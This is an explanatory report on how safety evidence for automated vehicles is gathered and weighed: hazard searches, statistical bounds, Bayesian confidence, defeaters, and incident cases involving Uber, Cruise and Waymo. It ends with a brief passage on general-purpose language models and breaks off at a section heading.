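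Developers also have to estimate how often a triggering condition coincides with a dangerous situation. Suppose a car spends 5% of its time near schools at the start of the school day, and 5% of its time driving into low sun. If the two were independent, they would coincide 0.25% of the time. But in winter the sun is low when school starts, so the true figure could be as high as 5%, 20 times as much. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), ISO 21448 requires developers to account for such dependence if they use the rarity of a scenario to argue that the risk is low.

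ISO 21448 does not require proof that area 3 is empty, which nobody could provide. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) quotes two requirements for accepting the risk from identified triggering conditions. The residual risk must be below the acceptance criteria the developers set earlier, and no known scenario may expose particular road users to an unreasonable risk, even if the average risk is low. For unknown scenarios, the chance of encountering a hazardous one has to be "sufficiently small". The standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating residual risk but sets no numerical limit.

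Developers therefore stop searching for hazards when they can argue that the remaining ones are rare enough, and someone has to judge that argument. A long search that finds nothing new is good evidence for it only if the search could have found the missing hazards.

The search for hazards also continues after release. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) notes that developers have to define a process for monitoring vehicles in use, which can include checking whether their estimate of the residual risk was accurate. They then analyse any new problem in the same way as earlier ones.

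### Estimating how much remains unseen

The Good–Turing estimate gives developers a way to put a number on what they have not yet encountered. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. It estimates the probability that the next observation will belong to a type that has not appeared before:

P(new type) ≈ n₁ ÷ N

N is the number of observations so far, and n₁ is the number of types that have appeared exactly once. Suppose a car has recorded 10,000 encounters with other road users, and 30 types of encounter appear only once in the records. The estimate is 30 ÷ 10,000, or 0.3%, so about three of the next 1,000 encounters should be of a type the car has never recorded.

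This works because each recorded encounter can be treated as if it were new and compared with the other 9,999. Its type is missing from the others in exactly 30 cases, the encounters whose types appear only once. If the next encounter comes from the same source, the chance that its type is new should be about 30 in 10,000.

Hauer and colleagues' method, described in the previous section, requires developers to choose how rare a type must be before they can ignore it. The Good–Turing estimate needs no such threshold because it covers all the unseen types together. This helps when there may be thousands of unseen types, each too rare to matter alone.

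Like that method, the estimate assumes that the encounters are independent. It also assumes that the environment is stable, so records from a dry summer can't be used to estimate how many new types will appear in winter. Burton points out that nobody can fully describe the distribution of inputs for something as complex as automated driving, so any measured failure rate only approximates the rate in use. This estimate is an approximation for the same reason. The count of 30 types also depends on chance, and could easily have been 20 or 40 in another sample of the same size.

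People also have to agree on how to sort encounters into types. If the developers use only "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "vehicle", each type will appear thousands of times and the estimate will be zero. If they treat every difference in clothing and posture as a new type, all 10,000 encounters will be unique and the estimate will be 100%. Neither figure is useful, and choosing the right level of detail is as hard as choosing the bins for operating conditions.

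The estimate's main limitation is that it measures how often unseen types of encounter occur, not how much harm they cause. Suppose a fleet has a million encounters a day, of which 0.3%, or 3,000, are initially of unseen types. If one in a million of these unfamiliar encounters leads to a serious collision, the fleet will have one such collision about every 11 months. If one in a thousand does, it will have three a day. The estimate is the same in both cases, so developers also need evidence about how the system responds to unfamiliar encounters.

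### Many rare hazards

Fixing each problem after it appears works well if there are only a few kinds of problem. Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, gave an example of two cars that each drive a billion test miles and meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average (Koopman, 2018). There are 100 kinds of surprise for the first car and 100,000 for the second, and each car's kinds are equally common. Fixing surprises as they appear hardly works for the second car. The last row of the table applies the Good–Turing estimate to Koopman's numbers.

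| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between surprises of one particular kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Expected surprises during the test | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Kinds seen at least once | Almost certainly all 100 | About 1,000, or 1% |
| Average distance between surprises after fixing every kind seen | No surprises left, with luck | 1.01 million miles |
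| Estimated chance that the next surprise is of a new kind, before any fixes | Close to 0% | About 99% |

Both cars had 1,000 surprises in a billion miles. The second car's developers could fix about 1,000 separate problems and improve its safety by only 1%. They could predict this from the number of surprises that occurred only once, but not from the total.

Koopman uses the term "heavy tail" for a distribution in which many rare events together carry much of the risk. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) argues that with such a distribution, it might not be enough for developers to drive until something fails, fix it and drive again. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* adds that each rare event is probably absent from the training data.

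The argument is sound if the tail is heavy, but the numbers are invented, and Koopman himself put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide. Developers would need data to tell whether real traffic resembles the first column or the second, and the answer may differ between a quiet suburb and a city centre, or between two cars on the same street. They could check whether types that appear only once keep accumulating. If ten times as many encounters produced ten times as many of these types, the estimate would still be 0.3%, and the list would be no closer to complete despite the extra driving.

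One reply is that a car doesn't need a separate fix for every rare event. A rule to slow down for any solid object in its path would deal with a sofa, an escaped kangaroo and a fallen tree, even if the car recognised none of them. Koopman partly agrees, writing in the 2018 post that using road data to imagine whole classes of unusual situations will help. But a general rule also leads back to ghost braking, because a car that brakes for every unfamiliar shape will brake for plastic bags and steam.

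Developers can also search for rare failures instead of waiting for them. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* argues that standard testing can waste most of its budget on uneventful runs, and that smarter testing can strengthen the evidence. Kodiak, a self-driving company, searches for rare failures with an in-house AI tool called BreakPoint. Kodiak's method for estimating risk also counts missing evidence against the system, which gives its engineers a reason to test scenarios they have barely explored. DNV and Kodiak both have a commercial interest in these methods. A targeted search can find rare combinations of known attributes much faster than ordinary driving can, but it can't find attributes that nobody has listed.

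### Three cases on the road

Three well-known cases help show whether overlooked hazards are the actual cause of failures. They are too few to establish how common each kind of failure is, and investigators and reporters don't choose cases at random.

In 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing the road.

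The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had designed it to wait one second before braking in such situations, because of concerns about false alarms. If a collision was unavoidable after that second, the software would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, but would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe. The operator was supposed to take over, but had been looking down towards a phone that was streaming a television show.

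Uber had listed and accepted this hazard, relying on the operator to handle it. The software was not designed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, yet Uber trained its operators to expect them, and some told investigators that they occasionally saw people cross this way. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. In a test-track reconstruction, a standard car of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed the anticipated risk.

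More driving would not have helped much, since the fleet had already covered the route about 50,000 times. A person whom the system keeps reclassifying is a more specific hazard than a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, and the NTSB's findings don't establish whether anyone at Uber had listed that more specific hazard.

**Cruise in San Francisco, 2023.** A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her and then stopped. The car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles the following month. In its recall report, Cruise told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, that the collision detection software could make a car pull over when it should have stayed where it was.

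Cruise had clearly considered what its cars should do after a collision, because it had written software to decide between stopping and pulling over. In this general form, the hazard was listed but poorly tested. Only Cruise's hazard analysis could show whether the company had also listed the specific case of a person trapped under the car. If it had not, even complete tests of ordinary collisions would not have revealed that hazard.

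Koopman (2024) raises another possible omission, which is who bears the risk. Risk is usually defined as a combination of probability and severity, and neither covers this. The crash happened at the edge of the Tenderloin, an economically distressed district where 11 of 74 robotaxi incidents in fire department records took place. The 11 incidents alone don't show that the district was at higher risk, because that also depends on how much the cars drove there. But a hazard list organised only by type of event wouldn't prompt anyone to check whether some districts face more risk than others.

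**Waymo and school buses, 2025–2026.** In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children. Waymo's cars had software to make them do this, and a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which gives Waymo's account, traces the cars' failure to stay stopped to an August 2025 update that changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After the update, the software could treat a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car could drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

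The hazard was therefore listed but poorly tested. The feature for not blocking buses already existed, and it caused this behaviour only in combination with the new predictions. In ISO 21448's terms, the update moved a familiar scenario from area 1 to area 3, because the scenario became unsafe while developers still had reason to think it was safe. If developers use the Good–Turing estimate to count types of failure, such a change also breaks the estimate's assumption of stability, because they can't use a record of the old software's failures to predict what an update will introduce.

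Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known event on 22 September 2025, soon after the company deployed the update widely. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that media reports prompted the agency to open an investigation on 17 October. Waymo finished installing a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles on 17 November, after what it described as successful validation. It knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions. A week later, an NHTSA official emailed Waymo to ask whether it would stop driving at school pick-up and drop-off times (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The school district in Austin, Texas, had requested this after documenting 19 violations.

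The problem recurred after the fix. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, the assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus was loading children. This was the same hazard, but this time a person's mistake contributed to it. Removing one cause of a listed hazard doesn't show that developers have found the others, and an STPA that left the remote assistant out of the control diagram would have missed this one.

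NHTSA opened a further inquiry on 9 November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had completed the fix, and that the agency will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later violations. Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is encouraging, but not every violation leads to a citation, and the first known event, in September 2025, did not.

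## How incomplete evidence is combined, and how much is enough

A clean record, such as Waymo's months without a school bus citation, becomes more convincing the longer it lasts. Statistical methods can measure how convincing it is, at least when everyone agrees on what counts as a failure and the system stays the same.

### What a failure-free record can show

Suppose a car has an unknown probability p of a serious collision in any one mile. If the miles are independent, the chance of driving n miles without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. The developers want to show that p is no higher than some limit b. If p were above b, the chance of a clean record would be less than (1 − b)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the distance they need:

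(1 − b)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − b) ≈ 3 ÷ b

After n miles without a collision, the developers can claim with 95% confidence that the collision rate is below about 3/n per mile. The 95% means that a car with a higher rate would have had at most a 5% chance of driving that far without a collision.

Burton and colleagues use a figure of 3.85 million km between collisions. Showing that a car achieves this requires driving about three times that distance, or 11.6 million km, without a collision. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving 50,000 km a year, would need a little over two years to cover that distance.

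The same calculation requires impractically long tests for the rarest failures. A typical limit for catastrophic failures in aircraft is one in a billion hours. A billion hours is 114,155 years, a figure Butler and Finelli used to argue that testing alone can't establish such low rates. The bound requires three times as long, so even 1,000 copies running day and night would need about 342 years.

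Deaths on the road fall between these two cases. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) discusses a RAND Corporation study that used the American rate for human drivers of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing that an automated car is at least as safe as human drivers takes 275 million miles without a death. Waymo's cars had covered roughly 100 million driverless miles by late 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *why autonomous vehicles need billions of miles* (2025). Even with no deaths, that mileage would only support an upper limit of 3 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate. Injuries and airbag deployments are much more common, so the same mileage provides far more evidence about them. Waymo's cars had far lower rates of both than human drivers.

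A good car can also fail a test that requires a clean record. If its true collision rate is a tenth of the limit, it still has a 26% chance of at least one collision in the required distance. Developers can allow for one collision by planning a test of about 4.7/b miles instead of 3/b.

### What the calculation assumes

The formula holds only if every mile carries the same risk, independently of the others, the test miles resemble those the car will drive in use, and someone notices every failure. Strigini, one of Zhao's co-authors, defends the RAND study's conclusion in a message quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion (Jones, 2025), but says it applies only if neither the car nor the way people use it changes and the mileage is the only evidence.

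Software updates break the first condition. Strictly, the count restarts at zero with each new version, because the old miles tested different software. A fleet that drives two million miles a month and receives monthly updates can't support a limit below about 1.5 collisions per million miles, however long it drives. Waymo's school bus problem began with an update, which shows why developers can't simply carry over the old miles. Fixing the cause of a collision also changes the software, so the fix can make the earlier record obsolete.

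Developers can still count some of the miles driven before an update as evidence if they have reason to think the update didn't make the car worse. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) considers a car whose learned components change often but whose backup system, which brings it to a safe stop, is simple and stays the same. If the backup prevents most accidents, the overall accident rate may stay roughly constant, though only as a first approximation, because an update also changes the situations in which the backup has to act. Zhao and colleagues also extend their mathematics to two linked failure rates, before and after a change, so that an assessor can state how confident they are that the new version is no worse.

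A falling rate of disengagements, in which a human driver takes over, is a poor substitute for this argument. Zhao and colleagues point out that drivers may trust an improving car more and pay less attention, so they might more often fail to take over when they should. A company judged by its disengagements would also have an incentive to reduce them without making the car safer.

The miles may not be independent either. A car that enters heavy rain may make several mistakes in a row, and one corrupted record in its memory can cause a series of failures. In the extreme case, the test miles could be so alike that the car would either pass or fail all of them, and ten million miles would then be no more informative than one.

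In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) analysed what happens when an assessor is not certain that tests are independent. In some cases, assuming independence does no harm. In others, a perfect record justifies less confidence than a record with a few failures, presumably because isolated failures are evidence that failures don't come in clusters. They also found that if an assessor's confidence before testing is below a minimum level, a growing run of successes eventually reduces confidence, because it starts to suggest that the tests are all alike.

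### Adding evidence from before the test

The zero-failure bound does not account for anything the developers knew before the first mile, so a careful team with a well-tested backup system has to drive the same distance as a team that has tested nothing. Bayesian statistics can include earlier evidence by starting from a prior, which describes how likely each possible failure rate seems before the test, and updating it with the results.

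A complete prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, but nobody has evidence that detailed. If the test then produces no failures, the conclusion can depend heavily on details of the prior that someone chose for mathematical convenience. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only one statement from the assessor, such as "I am 90% confident that the rate is at most one in 100 million miles". Among the priors that fit this statement, it uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

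Let ε be the rate the developers aimed for, and θ the assessor's confidence before the test that they achieved it. The required limit b is higher than ε. With no failures, the least favourable prior is easy to find. The θ part of the probability sits exactly at ε, the highest rate the statement allows, because that makes a clean record as unlikely as it can be for a good car. The rest sits just above b, where a car is too dangerous to accept but as likely as possible to produce a clean record anyway. Bayes' rule then gives the lowest confidence that the rate is within the limit after n failure-free miles:

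confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

Suppose the limit is one serious collision in 10 million miles (b = 10⁻⁷), the developers aimed for one in 100 million (ε = 10⁻⁸), and the assessor wants to reach 95%.

| Confidence before the test (θ) | Failure-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57 million |
| 50% | 33 million |
| 90% | 8.3 million |
| 95% | None |
| Zero-failure bound, with no prior | 30 million |

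Strong earlier evidence therefore saves more than 20 million miles. Weak earlier evidence makes the test longer than the zero-failure bound requires, because the two methods use 95% to mean different things. The zero-failure bound limits the chance that a bad car passes, while the Bayesian figure is the probability that this car is good, given that it passed. If most cars that reach the test are bad, a car that passes is less likely to be good. In this example, the two methods require the same distance when θ is about 56%.

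The 95% row is somewhat suspect because a developer who claims that much confidence in advance has already reached the goal and needs no road test. The argument then depends entirely on whether the claim is justified.

This method also cannot support a claim that the rate is below ε, however much testing is done, because the assessor's statement gives no reason to prefer any lower rate. If ε is one in 100 million miles, even a billion failure-free miles would not justify a claim of one in 200 million by this method, although the zero-failure bound would allow that claim.

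A single collision increases the required mileage far more here than in the simpler calculation. To handle collisions, the method needs the lowest physically possible collision rate, which is above zero because tyres and engines sometimes fail however good the software is. Zhao and colleagues suggest 10⁻¹⁵ per mile as an illustration. With that value and θ = 90%, one collision raises the required distance from 8.3 million miles to about 192 million. The increase is so large because the assessor's statement is consistent with a car so safe that a collision would be nearly impossible, so in the worst case a collision is overwhelming evidence that the car isn't that safe. An assessor with a more detailed prior would need fewer miles, but would have to produce evidence for that prior.

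### What could justify the prior

Process evidence can enter the calculation through θ. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ on the fraction of earlier systems, built and verified in a similar way, that turned out to be free of dangerous faults after long use. They would then lower this figure somewhat, because the records may be unreliable. Simulations without failures could raise it again.

Conformance to a standard helps to identify which earlier systems count as similar, but it does not show what fraction of similar systems meet their safety goal. This is another form of the inductive gap. By a rough calculation, an assessor would need 29 earlier systems that all met their goal to be 95% confident that at least 90% of similar systems do, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. If the goal is one collision in 100 million miles, showing that a single system met it takes about 300 million miles without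 a collision, or nearly 9 billion miles for all 29.

No one has such records for learned components. The more promising source is a conventional part of the car, such as a simple backup that monitors the learned components and can stop the car. Engineers can check it against its requirements with established methods, and similar devices in other industries have long histories. This evidence supports a high θ only if the backup catches nearly all the learned components' dangerous mistakes. A backup that relies on the same camera as the pedestrian detector may miss the same pedestrians the detector misses.

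Assessors can also avoid settling on one value of θ. In the example, 33 million clean miles are enough for anyone whose confidence was at least 50% beforehand. Two assessors who put θ at 60% and 90% would therefore both accept the car, even though they disagree about the developers' methods. After only 8.3 million miles, the decision would depend on which of them was right.

Zhao and colleagues show that the least favourable prior for one purpose, such as checking whether the failure rate is below a limit, may not be the least favourable for another, such as predicting the average failure rate. An assessor who reuses a "pessimistic" prior for a different question may therefore get an optimistic answer.

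### When the record of failures is too coarse

An accurate test log can still omit information the assessor needs. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider software that monitors an automated car's plans and either allows each one or intervenes. The software can fail by intervening on a safe plan (a false alarm) or by allowing a dangerous one (a miss). In their example, a log of 50,000 decisions contains two false alarms and two misses.

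Many real logs would record only that there were four failures. Salako and Muhammad found that an assessor who uses such a log can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when trying to be cautious.

Suppose, for example, that the developers expect one false alarm in 20,000 decisions and one miss in a million. In 50,000 decisions, they would expect about 2.5 failures, and there is a 25% chance of four or more, so the four failures in the coarse log are no reason for concern. But the chance of two or more misses is only about 0.1%, so the detailed log is strong evidence that the monitor misses dangerous plans much more often than they believed. The developers would not see this if they treated all four failures as equally serious.

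The type of failure can be hard to record. If the monitor allows a plan, engineers can often see afterwards whether the plan was dangerous. But if it intervenes and the car brakes, they can't observe what would have happened otherwise, so a safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary. They have to reconstruct the alternative, including how other drivers might have reacted, from data recorded before the intervention. Salako and Muhammad's method assumes these judgements are credible and doesn't model mistakes in them.

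The log should also include the software version and the driving conditions for each decision. Without them, an assessor can't tell whether two misses came from the current version in the rain or from a version the developers have since replaced.

### Discounting a test result

Statistical bounds account for chance but not for wrong labels or unrepresentative images. Such flaws add to the gap between the estimated failure rate and the rate in use, which *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) calls the "assurance gap".

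Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, try to include such doubts in the result. Their method, called subjective logic, divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. For r successes and s failures:

belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2), disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

In a worked example of the method, a network recognises 39,800 objects and misses 200, so its recall, the share of real objects it finds, is 99.5%. The sample is large, so the uncertainty is only 0.00005.

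The assessor then discounts this opinion by how much they trust the measurement. If t is the belief that the measurement is sound, the method multiplies both belief and disbelief by t and assigns the remainder to uncertainty. Label errors and doubts about representativeness each lower t. In the example, they reduce the expected recall to 98.76%, which corresponds to a combined t of about 0.985.

The average falls by less than one percentage point, but the range around it becomes much wider. The uncertainty rises to 0.015, the amount that would remain after testing only about 131 images. By these formulas, the lower 95% confidence limit drops from about 99.4% to about 97%, below the target for the network, which the original result had met comfortably.

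The calculation also shows that testing another million images would barely change the result, because the discount applies to all of them. Auditing the labels could help more, either by raising t or by revealing errors like the unlabelled pedestrians in the earlier example. Correcting those errors is more useful than applying a discount, because it replaces a general doubt with a measurement.

However, the figure of 98.76% is less objective than it looks. The method counts half of the uncertainty as success, because it starts from an even chance that the network finds an object. If it counted none, the expected recall would be 98.0%. If it assumed that unexamined cases would turn out like the examined ones, the figure would be 99.5% again. Someone also has to choose t, often by judgement. The lower limit is a better guide than the average, but it depends on the same choices.

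*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) applies the approach to a traffic cone detector that found 2,334 cones and missed 106. The test result starts with an uncertainty of 0.0008, and the method adds more because the data quality is in doubt. The method then updates the confidence while the system runs, so the safety case no longer has to rely on a figure fixed before release.

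### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

Some doubts don't fit any of these formulas. A hazard may be missing from the list, or the test team may have misunderstood what the braking requirement was for. A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in a safety case. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) propose searching for defeaters as systematically as engineers search for hazards, and recording them in the safety case.

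They distinguish two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a video of the car failing to stop for a child. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for the claim without showing that it is false. For example, engineers may have thoroughly checked their method for deciding whether each test result is correct, but on the previous version of the system. If the requirements have changed since then, that check doesn't show that the method is right about the new ones.

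To find undercutting defeaters, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. One of the measures they discuss is:

weight = [P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] ÷ [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e | not c) is the probability if the claim is false. The result is near 1 for strong evidence, near 0 for evidence that makes no difference, and negative for evidence against the claim.

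Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of safe systems and 80% of unsafe ones would pass an audit of conformance to a guideline. The weight of a pass is the difference between those rates divided by their sum, 0.15 ÷ 1.75, or about 0.09. A test that 95% of safe systems and 5% of unsafe ones would pass has a weight of 0.9. Both passes are evidence of safety, but a file that only lists them would make them look equally strong. Nobody knows the real figures for most guidelines, and Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting numbers into the formula. They think rough answers such as "low" and "high" are enough to identify evidence that would look much the same whether or not the claim were true.

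Assurance 2.0 is also stricter about the reasoning between claims. In an ordinary safety case, a developer might argue that the car is safe because the team has dealt with each hazard in the log. That argument supports the conclusion without guaranteeing it. Bloomfield and Rushby want such steps to be deductive where possible, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the supporting claims are. To make this step deductive, the developer would have to add claims that the log contains every hazard that matters and that dealing with each hazard separately also deals with their combinations.

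When the safety case states separately that a log is complete, an assessor can see how little evidence there is for that claim. Adding the claim doesn't make it true, and the search for unknown hazards shows that nobody can prove it. During development, a team can mark such a gap with a claim worded "something missing here" and return to it later.

SRI's research page *assurance cases* suggests judging the evidence and the reasoning in different ways. Whether a test result supports a claim is a question about knowledge that no formula can settle completely, while logic governs whether several claims together imply another. A safety case can fail in either way, so an overall score could hide whether the evidence or the reasoning needs attention.

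Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that testing alone is not enough for AI. The calculations above support this for very low failure rates. Testing may provide most of the evidence for a rate that developers can measure directly, such as one minor scrape in 10,000 miles, but someone still has to establish that the test was sound.

Developers often handle defeaters badly. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 46 papers and concluded that records of defeaters are inconsistent and hard to audit. In one of its examples, a small drone is supposed to fly safely in the current wind, and the defeater is that there may be unexpected turbulence higher up. A team could respond by setting a height limit, but if it records the defeater only as "resolved", someone might later raise the limit without knowing why it existed.

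Gohar and colleagues propose a card for each defeater, based on 16 criteria. It records who raised the defeater, which version and conditions it applies to, what the team did about it, what risk remains, and what would require reviewing it again. They have tried the cards on two systems but not with users, so there is no evidence yet that the cards help people find more problems.

### Bias and unreliable numbers

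People who build a safety case usually want the system to pass. Confirmation bias may lead them to look for evidence that supports it and to interpret ambiguous results favourably. Bloomfield and Rushby take this objection seriously, and note that outside reviewers often arrive only towards the end. By then, the developers may have spent years on the design.

Their remedy is for developers to consider, from the start, the opposite of each important claim and what evidence might support it. Developers can also write a countercase, a complete argument that the system is unsafe. For a pedestrian detector, they might begin with the conditions that have the fewest test images and try to show that the car would hit someone in those conditions.

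A team can still write a weak countercase and defeat it easily. Gohar and colleagues warn that poor records make it possible to game an audit this way. An independent team with access to the data would be harder to fool, particularly if its members lose nothing when the project is delayed. The assessor should also look at defeaters the developers rejected, since these show how the developers respond to inconvenient evidence.

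The other major objection is that nobody has shown that confidence figures are reliable. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 methods for calculating confidence in a safety case. Most proposals relied on an example with a plausible result, and only two included any empirical assessment. Graydon and Holloway then looked for cases in which each method would produce an implausible result and found them for nine of the 12, often by making small changes to the original examples.

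Averages can hide a serious gap here, as they did in the ODD Coverage Score. If an assessor is fully confident that the developers have controlled nine of ten hazards but has no evidence about the tenth, an equally weighted average still gives 90% confidence.

Counting defeaters has the same weakness. Herd and Burton discuss a method that reports how many defeaters the developers have eliminated, such as three out of five. They stress that this does not mean 60% confidence. The two that remain could be trivial, or either could be enough to make the car unsafe. Finding a new defeater would also lower the score to three out of six, even though the developers would know more.

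Herd and Burton's method uses different rules from simple averaging, but one of the nine methods with an implausible result relied on the same kind of opinion about belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Graydon and Holloway did not test this later version, but their demand for controlled experiments or historical studies still applies to it. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* concedes that such scores depend on subjective judgement.

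Conservative Bayesian inference is less open to the objection because its result follows mathematically from the stated assumptions. The objection still applies to θ and to the assumption that the miles are independent, but an assessor can question these two explicit assumptions more easily than a score that combines dozens of opinions.

Numbers can also be useful without being accurate, because an assessor can lower t from 0.985 to 0.95, or θ from 90% to 50%, and check whether the decision changes. If it doesn't, nobody needs to agree on the exact value. If it does, the assessor knows which piece of evidence to investigate next. But using the numbers to approve a car because its confidence score is 96% and the threshold is 95% would require the validation that Graydon and Holloway found missing.

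Claims about the value of defeaters also need evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby base their proposals on practical experience and theories of knowledge, not on a comparison of systems developed with and without them. There is good reason to search for defeaters, because each one identifies a particular problem that someone can check, but this doesn't show how many problems a search will miss.

### Deciding when the evidence is enough

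An assessor needs to settle the highest permitted failure rate, the confidence level, the length of the test and what counts as a failure before testing begins, because changing them afterwards can make a bad car look good. Suppose a car has exactly the highest permitted rate of one collision in 10 million miles. If the developers restart the count after every collision, the car will eventually drive 30 million miles without one. On average, this takes about 190 million miles, during which the car has about 19 collisions. The record of the final 30 million miles is accurate, but the assessor needs to see all the miles that this version has driven.

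Restarting is legitimate when the developers have changed the software to fix the cause of the earlier failures. Even then, those failures should still affect the assessor's confidence in the team before the next test.

Choosing a confidence level requires a judgment that is partly political, and an assessor shouldn't present it as a statistical result. In the example, asking for 99% confidence instead of 95% raises the requirement from 30 million failure-free miles to 46 million. Whether the extra assurance is worth the delay depends on how serious the failures are, what people would use in the meantime, and who would bear the risk.

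Bloomfield and Rushby propose a criterion called indefeasibility for the remaining doubts. The assessor must be sure that the team has dealt with every defeater it identified, and that no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Some doubts will always be left, and the criterion allows them if people have examined them and deliberately decided to accept them.

Suppose the car in the example has driven 33 million miles without a serious collision, but almost none of them in snow. This meets the statistical requirement, but the lack of snow driving is still a defeater for a claim about driving all year. The developers could test the car in snow or prevent it from driving when snow is forecast. They could also argue that snow is so rare where the car operates that the added risk is acceptable. An assessor might accept any of these responses if the evidence supports it. Ignoring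 the gap because the total mileage is high enough would not satisfy the criterion.

The criterion is hard to apply because nobody can check directly that no important doubt remains. An assessor has to judge the search for doubts instead, partly by considering whether independent people took part, whether they used different methods, and whether serious problems were still appearing in the latest rounds. If the last three reviews each turned up a new way for the car to hit a pedestrian, it is too early to stop searching, even if the developers have fixed all three.

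Salako and Muhammad describe an approach by Bishop and colleagues in which developers release a system in stages, so each decision only has to cover the next stage. For example, after a million miles without a collision, the zero-failure bound supports a limit of about three collisions per million miles. That is far too high for unrestricted use. But if the next stage covers only 100,000 miles and the true rate is within that limit, the expected number of collisions is at most 0.3, and probably much lower if there is good earlier evidence. Each collision-free stage can justify a somewhat larger one.

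This approach limits how many people a mistaken decision can harm, but it exposes some people to a system whose safety the developers haven't yet established. It is easier to defend when a trained safety driver is in the car and the vehicles stay away from places where a collision would do the most harm. The Uber crash in Tempe shows that a safety driver can't be the only protection.

Approval should also specify which events would reopen the case, including a collision, a software update, a move to a new city, and a type of failure considered nearly impossible in the safety case. After any of these, the assessor has to check which claims relied on the old conditions and whether the remaining evidence still supports them.

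## General-purpose models, whose uses cannot be listed in advance

A robotaxi company knows when its cars enter a new city, so it can reopen the safety case. The developer of a general-purpose model, such as the language models behind chatbots and coding agents, often can't tell when people start using it for something new. People may use the same model to translate a menu, write control software for a pump and ask about a rash. Habli and colleagues define a general-purpose model as one created without explicit consideration of the system in which it will run. Such a model has no operational design domain to divide into attributes and values, so nobody can calculate what share of its operating conditions the tests cover.

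The hazards of a general-purpose model are as hard to list as its uses. The developers of a pedestrian detector know what it is for, and most of its hazards are ways of failing at that task. A language model learns to predict text, and its developers find out afterwards what else it can do. Lee and colleagues point out that a traditional safety case relies on evidence that engineers have analysed every hazard, an approach poorly suited to capabilities that appear only after training. Those capabilities can also change when someone trains the model further, connects it to new tools or words a request differently. A business that builds on another company's model may not learn that the model has changed.

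Developers of the most capable models, known as frontier models, have mostly responded by choosing a different reference set, made up of a few possible catastrophes, such as an attack with a biological weapon. They test for capabilities that could contribute to these catastrophes. Habli and colleagues consider this work essential but argue that it leaves major gaps, because it provides little evidence about the harm a model could do as part of an ordinary product or service.

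### Frameworks, the EU code and SB 53

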